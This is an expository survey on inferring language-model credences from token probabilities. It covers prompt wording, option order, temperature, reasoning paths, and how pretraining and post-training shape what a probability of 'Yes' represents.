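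More capable models seem to give steadier answers. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered rephrased questions with nearly all "Yes" or nearly all "No", while Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split. But probabilities can vary even when the answers are steady. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) describes rewording a compound interest problem by, for example, replacing "least" with "smallest". Such edits can substantially change the probabilities of individual tokens in the response, even when the final answer is still correct. An assent ratio could likewise vary between 0.6 and 0.99 while every answer remains a yes.

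Averages over many questions can hide how much wording matters on single questions. *I-CALM* (2026) reports Brier scores of roughly 0.33 to 0.35 for GPT-4o mini across several paraphrased templates. Single questions could still shift a lot between templates if the effects on the average score cancel out.

A researcher can find a bad wording by asking several equivalent questions and looking for an outlying number. Adding a question with a different meaning is also useful, because a number that never changes would pass every test of stability. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator based only on the question's difficulty, ignoring the answer. It scored a perfect 1.00 for stability and 0.00 for sensitivity to differences in meaning. Many real methods had a milder version of this fault. They were robust, but had difficulty giving different scores to answers that meant different things. The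 size of an edit doesn't determine how much the number should change. In an example of Dixon's, a paraphrase changes the probability of one answer from 0.80 to 0.79, while a single negation changes it to 0.15.

Anything earlier in the conversation is part of the wording too. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) sets out a clean way to test for this. The researcher asks one yes-or-no question, inserts a "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, then asks a second question about the same thing and compares the log-odds:

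$$\kappa = \ell_{+} - \ell_{-}$$

Here $\ell_{+}$ and $\ell_{-}$ are the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question after an inserted "Yes" and an inserted "No", respectively. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No", with each probability summed over upper and lower case and over versions with and without a leading space. The two conversations differ by exactly one token, so any difference must come from the inserted answer. A $\kappa$ of 1 could move an assent ratio from 0.62 to 0.82. The simplest precaution is to start a new conversation for every question.

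The main version of that test also has a system prompt telling the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. With that prompt, a good model's probability of "Yes" to "Is chess a sport?" should be near the share of adults who would say yes. It could be 0.4 however sure the model itself was of the answer, if it has credences at all. One answer from a respondent is also evidence about how that person will answer the next question, so a large $\kappa$ wouldn't necessarily be a fault.

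### Averaging over wordings

Keeling and Street argue that any rule based on a single prompt arbitrarily favors one of many equivalent prompts. They consider pooling the answers to several wordings, a variant of repeated sampling, but say that this would need its own theoretical motivation. One would have to explain why a credence should show up in the pooled answers if it doesn't show up reliably in any single answer.

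Pooling requires further choices. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) puts each question in five wordings and compares several ways of combining the results. One averages the model's confidence in the selected answer, another counts how often the model gives that answer, and a third uses the entropy of the answers, which is low when they agree. Different methods can give very different results. Suppose three wordings give assent ratios of 0.60, 0.74 and 0.97. Their average is 0.77. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.84, because the log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 1. Counting answers gives 1.00, because "Yes" is more likely than "No" in all three wordings.

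One could defend averaging over wordings by treating each wording like an item on a psychological questionnaire. Each item measures the same quantity with some error, and the errors tend to cancel in the average. This works only if the errors are unsystematic. If every phrase built around "true" lowers the probability of "Yes", averaging over ten such phrases will give an estimate that is precise but too low. The researcher also has to choose the wordings, so some of the arbitrariness that Keeling and Street complain about moves from the prompt to the list.

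*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) suggests a different reason for varying the prompt. It treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and varies the prompt to bring out views that the most probable answer would hide. If a model is such a mixture, an average across wordings can be a good estimate without being a credence. For example, if half the wordings give 0.95 and the other half give 0.05, the average of 0.50 describes the mixture, but no view in it has a probability near 0.50.

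Keeling and Street ask for a reason to average a model's answers across prompts, and the best one is probably empirical. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested models on 500 cases in each of three fields, using 16 different prompts per case that asked for probabilities, decisions and bets. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden number for each case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. If a single number accounts for the answers to many different prompts, an average has a quantity to estimate. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate, and answers to equivalent decisions changed when the prompt presented them as bets.

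Smolin and Wilder worked with written answers and choices, so their result may not hold for the probability of "Yes". The same test would be easy to run on assent ratios, by checking whether the ratios from five wordings predict the ratio from a sixth. If they do, the choice of wording is still arbitrary, but it matters little because the wordings measure the same thing. If they don't, the average across wordings doesn't reflect any underlying degree of belief. In both cases, reports should give the spread across wordings alongside the average.

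### Open answers and their many phrasings

A yes-or-no question has few likely replies. With an open question such as "Who directed Fight Club?", the same answer can take many forms, and the probability is split among them. Suppose a model's replies have these invented probabilities.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sofia Coppola" | 0.32 |
| "David Fincher" | 0.28 |
| "Fincher" | 0.22 |
| "It was David Fincher" | 0.10 |
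| Everything else | 0.08 |

The model names Fincher 60% of the time, but that probability is split among several replies with the same meaning, so the most probable single reply is wrong. Researchers call this surface-form competition, a term that Wagner and Abend trace to Holtzman and colleagues (2021). It makes a credence read off one string too low, especially for answers that have many natural phrasings.

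The obvious remedy is to group replies by meaning and add up each group. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) did this in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, according to a separate classifier, and then calculated the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of group $c$. With "everything else" as one group, the example has an entropy of 1.49 if we count strings and 0.87 if we count meanings. The extra 0.62 is uncertainty about how to phrase "Fincher", and nobody who wants to know whether the model is sure of the director should care about it. Entropy measures how scattered the answers are overall. For a credence in one proposition, the relevant figure is the group's own total, 0.60 for Fincher.

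Grouping answers depends on someone's judgement of which ones mean the same thing. "Fincher" and "David Fincher" are equivalent as answers to this question, but they wouldn't be if the question asked for the director's full name. Wagner and Abend ask how to treat "probably heads" as a report of a coin toss, which is the problem of hedges again, and add that a realistic answer may mention several events at once. If the researcher lists the groups in advance, others can at least inspect them. Dixon compares adjusting this kind of measurement after seeing the results to altering a laboratory scale after observing the desired result.

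Dixon gives the most careful account so far of grouping phrases by the state they express. The researcher lists the states of interest and the phrases that express each, then adds up the probabilities of the phrases for each state. In Dixon's example, a model reads a patient's record, and "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both express the state *urgent*. The model gives these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for *urgent* is 0.60 both times, so grouping removes some of the sensitivity to wording.

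Some replies won't express any of the states. Dixon keeps their probability in a separate category, the unexpressed mass, and divides the totals for the states by the expressed mass $M$ that remains. With "yes" and "no" as the only states, this is the assent ratio. Dixon also works out how much the division magnifies mistakes. Let $e$ be the total error in the unnormalised probabilities, from phrases in the wrong group or missing from the list and from inaccurate probabilities for listed phrases. If $M$ is at least $m_0$, and $e$ is smaller than $m_0$, then

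$$\sum_k |\tilde p_k - p_k| \le \frac{2e}{m_0}$$

where $p_k$ is the correct normalised probability of state $k$ and $\tilde p_k$ is the measured one. An error of 0.03 allows a total discrepancy of 0.075 when the expressed mass is 0.80, and 0.30 when it is 0.20.

With only two states, any excess in one is a shortfall in the other, so the assent ratio can be off by at most $e/m_0$. In bad cases the error comes close to this limit. For the reticent model, the list of dissenting replies omitted one with probability 0.01, and the full expressed mass was 0.03. The ratio could therefore be wrong by up to 0.33, and it was wrong by 0.32 (0.95 instead of 0.63). A researcher can therefore set a minimum expressed mass before starting, and decline to report a credence when the mass falls below it.

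Dixon then uses a fitted function to turn the grouped probabilities into an estimate of the probabilities that the evidence supports, so that 0.60 for *urgent* might become 0.51. This correction is useful for making a good diagnosis, but not for measuring credence, because it pulls the number toward the right answer, whatever credence the model might have. Dixon says that the target is not an "inaccessible internal belief".

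Another method is to compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "Coppola directed Fight Club", without asking a question. Linguists use matched pairs like this to test models on grammar, since matching helps to control for sentence length and word frequency. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compares this method with yes-or-no questions and forced choices on 282 pairs, and finds that sentence probabilities favour the acceptable sentence significantly more often than chance in every model. Earlier comparisons found that models performed very differently when tested with questions and with sentence probabilities. The method seems risky for factual claims, because a true sentence such as "Bananas are yellow" can be improbable just because people rarely write it.

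### Multiple choice and the order of the options

Labelling the options "A" and "B" solves the problem that the same answer can be phrased in many ways, because the researcher only has to compare the probabilities of two tokens. But if a model tends to favour "A", or whichever option comes first, the measured probabilities will reflect that tendency as well as the model's credence in each answer.

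Suppose a model's bias toward the first option adds a constant $b$ to that option's log-odds, and the log-odds for "Yes" would otherwise be $c$. The log-odds for "Yes" are then $c+b$ when it comes first and $c-b$ when it comes second. Their average is $c$ and half their difference is $b$, so two prompts are enough to measure and remove the bias. If $c = 1.06$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74, and $b = 1$, the two orders give "Yes" probabilities of 0.89 and 0.51. Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.74, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.70. Two more prompts, in which "B" labels the first option, are needed to distinguish a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the first position.

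*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tested whether ten models could confirm what a speaker believed. Reordering the options, for example by putting "Yes" after "No", did not make any model's accuracy collapse. This is weaker evidence about the stability of credences than about the stability of answers. In the example above, "Yes" is the more probable answer in both orders, so accuracy would not change even though the measured credence moved by 0.38.

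Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, mention that labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They also tried 12 prompt templates with different instructions and option formats. When they scored Gemma-2, a small Google model, by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was 0.005.

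The model could evidently answer the questions under all the templates, but the scoring missed its answers under some of them. The same fault can distort credences read from option letters. A model about to write "The answer is B" gives little probability to any bare letter as its first token, so the ratio between the letters' probabilities may have little to do with its answer. Checking the letters' total probability will usually reveal the fault, as will comparing the most probable letter with a few complete replies.

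Some of the variation was real. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each test. Gemma-2's answers across all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder set. Presumably the model had no firm answer to many of the hard questions, so small changes in the prompt could change its response. In such cases, sensitivity to wording could itself be a sign of low confidence, which gives some support to averaging over prompts.

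*POSIX* (2024), an index of prompt sensitivity, counts changes in the log-probability of a fixed response as part of that sensitivity, but these changes needn't affect a credence. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that switching templates changes the log-probabilities of right and wrong options by similar amounts, and those of other tokens much less. If the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" both rise by 0.5, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, but if one rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, the log of that ratio changes by 1. The size of each change alone can't distinguish these cases, so a study of credence has to report the spread of the ratio.

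### Temperature and truncation

For the Yes-No approximation, which compares only "Yes" with "No", the effect of temperature is easy to calculate. Dividing every logit by $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$, so

$$cr_T = \frac{P(\text{Yes})^{1/T}}{P(\text{Yes})^{1/T} + P(\text{No})^{1/T}}$$

where the probabilities on the right are those at temperature 1. In the worked example "Yes" has 0.52 and "No" 0.18.

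| Temperature | Log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Keeling and Street argue that confidence measured by repeated sampling can't be a reliable sign of a model's credence. A credence would have to be encoded in the weights, but the user sets the temperature and can get almost any degree of apparent confidence by adjusting it. The same argument applies equally to probabilities read directly.

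The argument has limits. All three ratios in the table are above one half, and the user's choice of temperature changes how confident the model looks but not which of two propositions has the higher ratio. Anyone who knows the temperature can undo its effect by multiplying the log-odds by $T$.

This behaviour disappears when the researcher adds up several words on each side. Suppose assent consists of "Yes" at 0.52 and "yeah" at 0.06, while dissent consists of four different words at 0.05 each. The ratio at temperature 1 is 0.58/0.78, or 0.74 as before. At 0.5 it is 0.96, because lowering the temperature shrinks small probabilities relative to large ones, and the dissent is split across four small probabilities. A low temperature therefore makes surface-form competition worse.

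Truncation damages the estimate more than temperature does. With top-p sampling, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$, and with top-k sampling, only from the $k$ most probable tokens. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.93 and "No" has 0.05. At $p = 0.9$ the set contains only "Yes", so a thousand trials will all return "Yes" and give an estimated credence of 1, although "Yes" has only about 0.95 of the two answers' combined probability. No calculation on these samples can recover the probability of "No". A frequency of exactly 0 or 1 over many trials is a reason to check the sampling settings.

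In reply to their own argument, Keeling and Street point out that temperature 1 and top-p sampling with $p = 1$ are not arbitrary settings. Training typically uses temperature 1, so the probabilities at that setting are the ones that training corrected whenever the model predicted the wrong token. Top-p sampling with $p = 1$ leaves this distribution unchanged. They recommend these settings to anyone who wants to infer credences from answer frequencies. The settings avoid these particular distortions, but Keeling and Street still see no positive reason to think that the frequencies reveal credences.

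The reply works well for pretrained models but is weaker after reinforcement learning. As Wagner and Abend explain, a model maximises reward by putting all the probability on the best response. Only the penalty for moving too far from the starting model prevents this, and the developer sets the size of that penalty.

The weight of the penalty acts somewhat like a temperature. With the usual kind of penalty, ideal training adds the difference in reward between the two answers, divided by the weight, to the log-odds. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.74 and "Yes" earns 0.5 more reward than "No". A weight of 0.25 adds 2 to the log-odds and raises the ratio to 0.96. Halving the weight adds 4 and raises it to 0.99. Temperature 1 reproduces the trained distribution in both cases, but the developer has partly chosen how sharp that distribution is. If the developer sampled responses at another temperature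 during reinforcement learning, there may be no single training temperature.

Temperature 1 is still the right convention for reporting, because it describes the network as it is and lets others repeat the measurement. But once a model has been post-trained, we can no longer assume that temperature 1 is the natural scale for its credences. Keeling and Street's distinction between what is in the weights and what the user chooses doesn't settle the scale, because post-training has already put the developer's choice into the weights.

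### Getting hold of the probabilities

A researcher who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, but a commercial service may return a few probabilities or none. Hua and colleagues could score only their four open models by option probabilities. For the three proprietary ones, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they had to rely on written answers. Dixon obtained token probabilities for GPT-4.1 mini in 2026, but only for the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. Access depends on the service and the settings as well as the model, so a study should record what the service returned.

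A token missing from the returned list still has some probability, but no more than the least probable token on the list, and all the missing tokens together can have no more than what the list leaves over. Suppose the service returns "Yes" at 0.93 and four irrelevant tokens, the smallest at 0.005, and the list leaves 0.01 unaccounted for. "No" can then have at most 0.005, so the Yes-No approximation lies between 0.995 and 1. If several missing words could express disagreement, the lower limit is 0.93/0.94, or 0.989. These limits are quite tight for a confident model, but they would be much looser if the list were short and most of the probability went to openings like "Well" and "The".

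Dixon avoided the problem in part of the study by allowing only three reply codes, which together received more than 0.9999998 of the probability. Results from that restricted format may not hold for free text.

Some services might also apply the user's temperature before reporting the probabilities. Sending the same prompt at two temperatures will show whether a service does this, since the reported probabilities should be identical if it calculates them before applying the temperature.

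### Before, during or after reasoning

A reasoning model has often stated its conclusion in the intermediate steps before it gives its answer. If the text already contains "so Fincher did direct it", the next token is almost certain to be "Yes". A probability of 0.99 then mostly measures how reliably the model repeats its conclusion. Another run on the same question might reach the opposite conclusion with an equally high probability on the answer token.

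The probability of the answer to the question alone is an average over everything the model might write first:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid q, r)$$

where $r$ ranges over reasoning paths. Suppose 70% of the paths end with a probability of 0.99 for "Yes" and 30% end with 0.02. The average is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.02$, or 0.70. No single path gives anything near this number.

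Nobody can list all the paths, so the researcher has to sample some of them, and this reintroduces the sampling noise that token probabilities had avoided. In this example, the results of single paths have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.14 with ten paths and 0.04 with a hundred. The method is hardly different from counting answers, because nearly every path gives a value close to 0 or 1.

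Smolin and Wilder measured how much the probability a model gives depends on the reasoning before it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about cases such as how likely a certain player in a game of Werewolf was to be the werewolf. For each of 30 cases per field, they sampled five stretches of reasoning and asked several times for a probability after each. The reasoning prompt didn't ask for a number, so that the later answers would not simply copy one. About half of the variation in the probabilities given for one case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning.

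If half the variance is between paths, averaging 25 answers after a single path leaves 52% of the variance of one answer, while averaging one answer from each of 25 paths leaves 4%. Repeating the final question takes little compute, but it doesn't reduce the variance between paths. The figures concern probabilities written out in text by two models, neither of them among the strongest in the study, and the share of variance between paths could well be different for the probability of "Yes".

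Unexpressed mass, the probability on neither assent nor dissent, complicates averaging over reasoning paths. Suppose the 70% of paths that favour "Yes" end with 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No", but the other 30% mostly end in "I can't tell", with only 0.002 for "Yes" and 0.098 for "No". The assent ratio is 0.99 after the first kind of path and 0.02 after the second. Averaging these ratios across paths gives 0.70, with an undecided path counting as much as a decided one. Adding up the assent and dissent over all paths before dividing gives 0.95, the assent ratio for the model's output as a whole, because the undecided paths add little to either total. A large gap between the two results means that the model often finishes reasoning without an answer, and the researcher should report that instead of choosing between 0.70 and 0.95.

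It is unclear which of these numbers is the credence. A researcher could make the model answer immediately, without reasoning, which yields a single repeatable number. But developers train reasoning models to reason first, so an immediate answer may come from a mode in which the model is rarely used and performs poorly. The researcher could also interrupt the reasoning at intervals and read the ratio each time. This shows when the model settles on an answer, provided the service reveals the reasoning and lets the researcher continue from a partial text.

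People's credences also change while they think. Someone asked whether 391 is prime may start with a credence of 0.6 and drop to near 0 after noticing that it is 17 times 23. Both are her credences, at different times. If the model has credences, the probability after one completed reasoning path is the best candidate for its credence at the end of that path. It is misleading as a description of the model in general, because another path might have led to the opposite answer. Smolin and Wilder found that responses after one path usually predicted other responses after the same path better than responses after a different one, although different paths still had a good deal in common.

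The average of 0.70 over reasoning paths describes what the model tends to conclude, which is useful for predicting its answers. It needn't be a credence that the model has at any moment. A person who expects to end up at 0.99 with probability 0.7 and at 0.02 otherwise should already have a credence of about 0.70. But a model's immediate answer and its average over paths come from different inputs to the network, so they may not match. If the immediate ratio is 0.40 and the average is 0.70, anyone reporting either number has to state whether the model reasoned first.

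## What training makes the probability stand for

A researcher who has fixed the wording, the temperature and the point in the reasoning can read off a definite probability of "Yes", such as 0.74. Its meaning depends on how the model was trained. Each stage of training pushes the probability toward the value that scores best at that stage. Real models never quite reach that value, but knowing it lets us say what the probability estimates, and therefore what would count as an error.

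### Pretraining and the frequency of text

Suppose the training text contains 100 passages that ask whether a certain false claim is true. The reply is "Yes" in 90 of them and "No" in 10, and nothing else in the passages helps to predict which. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of $p$ and "No" the rest, its average penalty is

$$L(p) = -0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

Statisticians call this average the cross-entropy. It is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.47 at 0.99. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 slightly lowers the penalty on every "Yes" but doubles the penalty on every "No", from 2.3 to 4.6. The minimum is at exactly 0.9, the frequency of "Yes". A penalty whose average is always smallest when the probability equals the true frequency is a proper scoring rule.

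Cross-entropy therefore rewards accurate probabilities about what text comes next. A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.1 would be closer to the truth about the claim, but its average penalty would be 2.08.

A claim has no single text frequency, because the frequency also depends on the rest of the passage. If the 90 affirmations come from forums and the 10 denials from fact-checking sites, the ideal probability of an affirmation is near 1 after text that looks like a forum and near 0 after text that looks like a fact-check. A bare question doesn't indicate the source, so the ideal probability is a weighted average of the two.

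A model trained on contradictory text doesn't always split its probability according to how often each answer appears. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on conflicting answers tend to prefer the correct one. Its experiments use mathematical texts in which each problem appears twice, once with the right solution and once with a corrupted one. The score, which has the same form as the assent ratio, is the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of the correct and false answers. A model that matched the answers' frequencies would score 0.500, so any preference for the truth must come from something other than frequency. The paper suggests that this preference may not hold when the errors are consistent with one another, as popular misconceptions often are.

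Truth might also matter in pretraining because falsehoods may cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were certainly false, but the chance that two events from the same article were both false was 0.0009, twice what it would be if they were independent. So finding one false event in an article raises the chance that another is false from about 2% to 4%. A network that tracks whether a document is reliable can use this to predict text better. The labels are a loose proxy for false statements, though, since an accurate article can mention an event to deny that it happened.

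*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The prompt gave examples with obvious answers, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had only learned what sounds true would do badly on them. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true instead of improving steadily. More pretraining therefore does not guarantee that the probability of "Yes" will move toward the truth.

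### Bananas and faithful reports

Text frequencies match the frequencies of events when people report every event faithfully and nothing else gets into the text. If witnesses record the result of every toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then 60% of the reports are "heads", and the ideal pretrained model gives "heads" a probability of 0.6. Wagner and Abend mention three ways this can fail: the writer may think the outcome too obvious to mention, observe it badly, or lie about it.

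People tend not to mention what is obvious, which researchers call reporting bias, and bananas are the standard example. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, report that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. A predictor that followed these counts when choosing between the two colours would give green a probability of 0.81. Paik and colleagues also asked crowdworkers about the colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with text. In Google Books, a colour word came before an average of 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. The models they tested, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion weights, did no better than the counts.

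Larger models did much better on the same objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, prompted models with "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the most frequent colour in Google Books is right 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82.3% of the time and Google's largest PaLM model 80.8%. Without examples, they scored 71.2% and 53.0%.

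This makes bananas a poor example of what large models get wrong, but their probabilities may still be about text. People who write "most bananas are" usually go on to write "yellow", so a perfect predictor of text would also give yellow a high probability. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that large models may have learned that unusual colours rarely appear alongside words like "most". Counting adjectives in front of "banana" was a bad way to estimate how often "yellow" follows "most bananas are".

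The same goes for a yes-or-no question, where the relevant frequency is how often people answer "Yes" when someone asks whether bananas are yellow. Bias in descriptions of bananas may hardly affect that frequency. A different bias could affect it, because people seldom ask questions whose answers everyone knows. In writing, "Is it the case that p?" may often introduce a correction.

People also sincerely report false beliefs, so unreported facts are only part of the problem. Wagner and Abend consider a population in which 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% aren't sure. A model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't assign a 10% probability to the Earth being flat just because 10% of people believe it.

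The share of people who affirm a claim can also be lower than the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 101 people judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. A reader who learned that about 60% of them affirmed the claim should then be far more than 60% confident of it, but the ideal pretrained model would give "Yes" a probability of 0.6 because that is how often the next writer says it.

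### Three targets for one probability

Wagner and Abend argue that researchers confuse three quantities that a model's probabilities could be estimating. They made the argument in a 2025 paper then titled *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, which they revised in May 2026. Distribution estimation aims at the frequencies in the model's training text, response prediction aims at the best answer, and the third target is the probability of the event itself.

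They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.6, and that people who write about coins overuse "heads", so that 70% of the relevant text says "heads". (Both figures are for illustration.)

| Target | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| Frequency in text | 0.7 |
| Best answer | 1 |
| Probability of the event | 0.6 |

The value of 1 can look like a mistake, since nobody should be certain of heads. But consider someone who has to guess each toss and wants to be right as often as possible. If she says "heads" with probability $s$, her expected accuracy is

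$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s$$

Always saying "heads" makes her right 60% of the time. Saying it 60% of the time makes her right only 52% of the time, because $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Accuracy rises linearly with $s$, so she should say "heads" every time, even though her credence in heads stays at 0.6. Likewise, if training rewards a model only for correct answers, its probability of "heads" should go to 1, and this needn't reflect any increase in confidence.

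Pretraining can lead to the same result if the text consists of predictions. If a hundred forecasters know the coin is biased toward heads and want to be right, they all write "heads", so a perfect pretrained model gives "heads" a probability of 1. The model is still trained with cross-entropy and its probabilities are still calibrated, but they describe what forecasters write rather than how the coin lands.

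Wagner and Abend describe the writer of a text as an agent with beliefs and goals. Let $b$ be the writer's beliefs and $f$ a way of turning beliefs into words, such as reporting what she saw or making her best guess. After a prompt $x$, the probability that the text gives the answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{f} p(f \mid x)\, p(f(b) = y)$$

If the writer hasn't seen the outcome, this equals the probability of the event when her beliefs about the probabilities are right and she chooses her answer at random in proportion to them. Neither condition is safe to assume. Choosing at random would be odd for someone who wants to be accurate, although Wagner and Abend note that people tend to add some randomness to their predictions.

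A prompt often leaves open what kind of text it belongs to. Suppose the writer is equally likely to be a witness who reports the result of a coin toss or a forecaster who always says "heads". If the chance of heads is 0.6, the ideal probability for the token "heads" is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1$, or 0.8, which is neither the chance of heads nor anyone's credence in it. Examples in the prompt can make one kind of writer more likely, and post-training changes which kind the model imitates by default.

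The answer to a question like "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" isn't random, so it has no probability between 0 and 1 in the ordinary sense. Here the third target is the probability that an answer is correct, given the available information. Suppose a model can't distinguish between a hundred such questions, and the right answer to 60 of them is "Yes". Its accuracy is highest if it answers "Yes" to all hundred. The assent ratio would then be 1 for every question, but it would also be 1 if the right answer to 95 of them were "Yes". The ratio would therefore show only whether the credence is above or below one half.

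This is why Wagner and Abend think much of the research on overconfidence rests on a "category error". They discuss two models asked when the economist Mark Bils was born. One outputs "March 22, 1958", and the other gives the same date with a hedge. If the goal is accuracy, both should give that date every time, so a high probability for the date shouldn't count as evidence that the hedge was unnecessary. They hold that, after post-training, an answer's probability isn't meant to equal its chance of being right. Calibration tests can measure how far the two differ in practice.

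That criticism seems right when someone infers a defect in the model from the gap alone. But a user who reads 0.99 as the chance that the date is correct will be misled whether or not the model is at fault. If the gap is a category error, the fault lies in reading the probability this way, and anyone measuring credence needs to know whether that reading is valid.

### The dispute over Hu and Levy's experiments

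Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to measure which word a model predicts after "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can read the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after these words, or can quote the words in a question and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy write that a model that answered such questions perfectly "should have identical probability distributions" in both cases.

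Wagner and Abend reject this. After the bare words, the probability of "are" should equal its frequency in such text, say 0.7. After the question, "are" is the right answer as long as it is the most frequent continuation, so its probability should be close to 1. They interpret the difference that Hu and Levy found between the two methods as the result of good performance on two different tasks, not a deficiency.

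They are right about the ideal, but it explains only some of the results. Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models from 2022 and earlier. One experiment scored the log-probability of the word that actually ended a sentence. A perfect answerer could do badly on this because it gives almost no probability to the second most likely word, which is sometimes the actual one. The other three experiments scored only which option was more probable. For example, the model had to give "The archer released the arrow" a higher probability than "The archer released the interview". Moving all the probability to the best answer can't lower these scores, because it doesn't change which answer is best. Direct measurement still nearly always did better, although the two strongest GPT models were exceptions in the archer experiment.

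One of the grammar experiments also favored the direct method, which compared the probabilities of a good and a bad sentence, while the prompts showed the model one sentence at a time and asked whether it was good English. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences in the same prompt, accuracy rose for all the models that had been doing better than chance, but direct measurement was still more accurate. These models probably couldn't use all the information in their probabilities to answer a question.

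Hu and Levy compare this to the linguist's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, how she uses it on a given occasion. They suggest that a model's competence lies in its probabilities for whole sentences and its performance in its answers to prompts. If so, the assent ratio reflects performance, since it comes from asking the model a question. A ratio near 0.5 for a true claim would then be weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Wagner and Abend's point is a separate reason to treat a ratio near 1 as weak evidence of a strong belief.

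### Asking for the probability

Wagner and Abend's remedy is to ask the model to state the probability, which they call second-order prediction. Someone trying to be accurate about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has reason to say "heads" every time when asked how it will land, but "60%" when asked how likely heads is. The best answer to the second question therefore states the probability. A perfect model would put nearly all of its next-token probability on "60", and the meaning of that answer would convey its uncertainty about the coin.

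They concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, although they cite work that found them better calibrated than token probabilities. Stated probabilities are also coarse, and a model can't list every possible short story with its probability. They see these as limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. To remove a bias toward "heads" from the token probabilities, a developer would instead have to change the training text or the penalty. They also suggest having a model reason its way to an explicit statistical model, such as a logistic regression, and taking the probabilities from that.

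The contrast is a little too favourable to stated probabilities. A rater who reads "60%" and then sees the coin land tails can't tell whether the answer was good, and might prefer a model that sounds sure. Rewarding stated probabilities properly takes a scoring rule and many checked cases, and a developer who has those could also use them to train the token probabilities. Wagner and Abend's argument shows that stated and token probabilities have different ideals under the most common rewards, but not that token probabilities can never have the right ideal.

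A stated probability isn't a credence by definition either, because "There is a 60% chance of heads" is a claim about the coin. For a settled fact, such as who directed a film, we can naturally read "75%" as a report of confidence, but that report could be wrong.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues ask which kinds of training could give a model beliefs at all. They assume, though it is often doubted, that a network's internal states represent the world. They argue that representing something still isn't enough for believing it, because a belief must also have truth as its standard of correctness. Someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant, and nothing is wrong with her imagining just because it is false, but if she believes it, her belief is defective for that reason alone, however much it helps her in the kitchen.

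They argue that, by this test, a pretrained model has no beliefs. Its internal states exist to help assign the right probabilities to the next token, and they are correct if they do. The network may well contain a model of the world, because such a model makes text easier to predict. But if a simpler and less accurate picture of the world predicted the text just as well or better, the network's states would still be doing their job, even though the picture was false.

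They see three ways for truth to become part of the standard. Post-training can reward truthful answers, which gives the network's states the function of being truthful. A model can receive input from a camera or another sensor whose function is to show how things are. Or developers can choose the training text for its truth. Text that just happens to be mostly true isn't enough, because a state's function depends on what it is supposed to achieve, not on how things turn out.

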